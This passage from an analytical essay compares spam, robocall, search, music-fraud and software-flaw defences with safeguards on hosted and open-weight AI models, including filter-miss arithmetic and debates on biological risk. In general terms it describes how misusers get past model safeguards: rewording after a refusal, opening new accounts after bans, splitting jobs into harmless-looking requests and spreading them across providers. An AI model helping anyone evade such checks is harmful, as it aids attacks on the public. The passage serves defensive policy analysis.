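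The Deezer case shows that uploading a song achieves very little by itself. The uploader still needs listeners, or fake listeners good enough to fool Deezer. Deezer also controls the royalties, like an email provider that also runs the spammer's bank. It doesn't have to delete a suspicious track, so mistakes do less harm, though a musician whose track the detector wrongly labels could lose listeners and income.

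### More flaws than anyone can fix

Among these cases, software flaws are the least like spam. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

When the total number of flaws doubles, a steady 1.4% share means that attackers exploit twice as many. At that rate, they use about 1,400 flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 if the total is under 50,000. The comparison is approximate because attackers may not yet have exploited some of this year's flaws, or may have done so without anyone noticing.

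A newly recorded flaw can be good news for defenders, because the finder may be trying to get it fixed. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed that many in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and attributes the volume to language models. Smaller projects often have nobody to fix flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although some of the reports may have been recent.

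Attackers and defenders both get very clear feedback on software exploits, because an exploit either works or fails. Attackers can also learn where a flaw was from the published fix, as the AI agents that Google described in November did, and this puts anyone who hasn't installed the fix in more danger than before. A spam filter, by contrast, can block a message without revealing why. Defenders have the advantage that attackers can't keep exploiting a flaw once everybody has patched it, whereas spammers can reword a message indefinitely.

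### The conditions side by side

The table below compares these contests. Several entries are judgements, and the entry on software flaws leaves out the largest companies, which can find and fix flaws in their own products.

| Condition | Email | Phone calls | Search | Music on Deezer | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one defender see most of the traffic? | Large providers see a lot | No, each call crosses several companies | Yes | Yes, on its own service | No, thousands of groups maintain software |
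| How fast do labels arrive? | Within minutes for bulk mail | Slowly, through complaints and tracing | Slowly, and they are often doubtful | Quickly, if the detector works | Quickly for a demonstrated flaw, slowly for a hidden attack |
| Does the attacker see results? | Rarely | Yes, when people answer | Yes, rankings are public | Yes, through plays and payments | Yes, almost at once |
| What does it cost to change what is detected? | Nothing for wording, more for reputation | Little for a number, more for a carrier | Little for a new site, more for a trusted one | Probably little | The cost of finding another flaw, which AI is lowering |
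| Is there a chokepoint? | Banks, for goods sold by card | Perhaps a few dozen carriers | Commission programmes | Royalty payments | No obvious one |
| What does a false positive cost? | A message in the junk folder | Possibly an urgent call | An honest site's visitors | A musician's income | An update that breaks a working system |
| Does harm need volume? | Yes, except in targeted fraud | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No, one flaw can be enough |

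Five contests are too few to work out statistically how much each of the seven conditions matters, but a few comparisons are still useful. Google sees everything, yet the advantage still alternated between it and spammers, so an overview isn't enough if the labels are poor and the attackers can see their results. Email providers have fast labels as well as an overview, and most of their attackers can see almost nothing of their results.

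Chokepoints seem to help only when whoever controls them loses money by tolerating abuse. Banks faced fines and Deezer has to pay the royalties, while the carriers that pass on robocalls earn money from them. This could matter a good deal for AI misuse, because many of the possible chokepoints are businesses that sell to the attackers.

### When one success is enough

Suppose attackers make a million attempts and a filter blocks 99.9% of them. A thousand get through.

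If 1,000 advertisements get past a filter and each recipient takes 4.4 seconds to recognise and delete one, they waste about 73 minutes of other people's time. If each of the 1,000 emails instead led to an average business email compromise loss of $123,000, the damage would be $123 million. That would be terrible for the victims, but an economy can absorb it, and most fraudulent emails that arrive don't succeed. If each email killed a thousand people, a million people would die, and the filter would be considered a failure.

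For harm of that last kind, the relevant measure is the chance that even one attempt succeeds. To keep that chance below 1% over a million attempts, the filter could miss at most about one attempt in 100 million, which is 100,000 times stricter than blocking 99.9%. Such a filter would also be hard to verify, because it would take roughly 300 million test attacks without a miss to be reasonably confident that it met this standard.

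Fortunately, getting past a filter is only one step. Let m be the share of attempts that the filter misses and s the chance that an attempt which gets past it actually causes the disaster. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in N attempts is

1 − (1 − m × s)^N.

These invented figures show what happens when attackers receive a better tool.

| | Share the filter misses (m) | Chance that a missed attempt succeeds (s) | Chance of at least one disaster in a million attempts |
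|---|---|---|---|
| Crude attackers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| The same attackers with a better tool | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Better tool and a much better filter | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the first row, most of the protection comes from the attackers' incompetence. The filter performs equally well in the second row, so someone watching only its block rate would see no change.

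Real attempts to get past a safeguard aren't independent. Once somebody finds a way through, others can copy it until the provider closes the gap, so failures come in clusters. A spam filter can tolerate a cluster because complaints about the first missed messages help it block many more. When a failure causes a disaster, complaints come too late to prevent the harm.

### Hosted and open-weight models

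A hosted AI model runs on computers that its provider controls, and people send it requests over the internet. The provider can read or scan those requests, refuse some of them and ban the user. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this.

| Condition | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Does one defender see the traffic? | The provider sees requests, but seldom what the user does with the answers | Nobody sees it |
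| How fast do labels arrive? | Slowly, because victims rarely know which model an attacker used | The developer gets none |
| Does the attacker see results? | Yes, a refusal is obvious | Yes, and can test in private without limit |
| What does it cost to change what is detected? | Another wording, or another account after a ban | No detection to get around |
| Is there a chokepoint? | Yes, the provider | Possibly companies that rent out hardware |
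| What does a false positive cost? | An honest user gets no help or loses an account | None |

A hosted model is therefore harder to defend than email in some respects. Users who get what they want have no reason to report themselves, and an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking requests or spread it over several providers. But the provider can watch how one account behaves over weeks, which reveals more than any single message does.

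Rare misuse also makes false positives a serious problem. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning a serious attack. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. The provider can't ban everyone it flags, so somebody has to investigate. Security researchers and biology students will be heavily overrepresented among the innocent people flagged.

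Open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so a ban mostly delays an attacker who can run an open-weight model. Defenders can still benefit from that delay if they use it, for example, to find and fix flaws before the same ability becomes available to anyone.

An open-weight model also removes only one layer of defence. Phishing emails written on a criminal's private computer still have to pass Gmail, and the money still has to go through a bank. Like spam, fraud needs many victims and leaves evidence, and other companies can learn from the attempts that reach them. But a rare, severe attack may never pass through a system with data on similar attacks.

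### Do the old defences carry over?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a phisher. They would therefore rely mainly on defences where attackers use the output, such as email scanners, browser warnings and operating system security features. Defenders developed these over decades against human attackers and can strengthen them against AI. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would likewise concentrate on screening people who try to buy the necessary materials.

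The evidence on fraud mostly favours defenders. AI rewording got less than a tenth of old spam past SpamAssassin when the headers were intact, because the filter checked more than the wording. American robocalls haven't multiplied since voice cloning became cheap, although call counts don't measure whether each call has become more convincing.

People who work on phone fraud are more pessimistic. In Broadband Breakfast's *How to Fight Back Against Fraudulent Robocalls* (2026), panellists warned that anti-fraud tools can't keep pace with scammers who use cheap internet calling and AI. TNS similarly argues that enforcement alone won't keep up, and describes scammers imitating relatives' voices. TNS has a commercial interest in this view because it sells protection, but there is some reason to worry about scammers posing as people their victims trust. Ferrara describes a 2006 experiment at Indiana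 University in which 16% of people gave their login details to a phisher they didn't know and 72% to one posing as a friend. If AI makes it cheap to pose as a friend, fraud could become much more profitable even if filters block the same share of attempts.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more fundamental objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that society has been protected partly because people with the skill to cause mass death, such as trained virologists, seldom want to, and those who do want to usually lack the skill and discipline. AI could give them the skill. He is more hopeful about computer security, where defenders can use AI too, than about biology, because a disease spreads by itself, unlike a vaccination campaign. Anthropic sells hosted models, so it benefits if governments distrust models that anyone can download, but that has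 no bearing on whether his argument is sound.

Amodei is worried about s in the formula, and Narayanan and Kapoor would add more barriers after the model to keep s low. Both positions allow for controls outside the model. They disagree mainly about whether those controls would hold if far more people could attempt an attack.

The phone network is a discouraging precedent for relying on suppliers to screen their customers. Thousands of phone companies had a duty to keep illegal calls off their networks, and scammers went to the few that didn't take it seriously. Screening by 99% of companies would still be worthwhile against robocalls, because it would raise scammers' costs and reduce the number of calls, but a biological attacker may need only one careless supplier.

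The 2026 laboratory trial with novices suggests that the skill barrier still held against mid-2025 models, but it can't show how long the barrier will last. The evidence from spam doesn't answer that question either, because spam never involved attackers who needed only one success.
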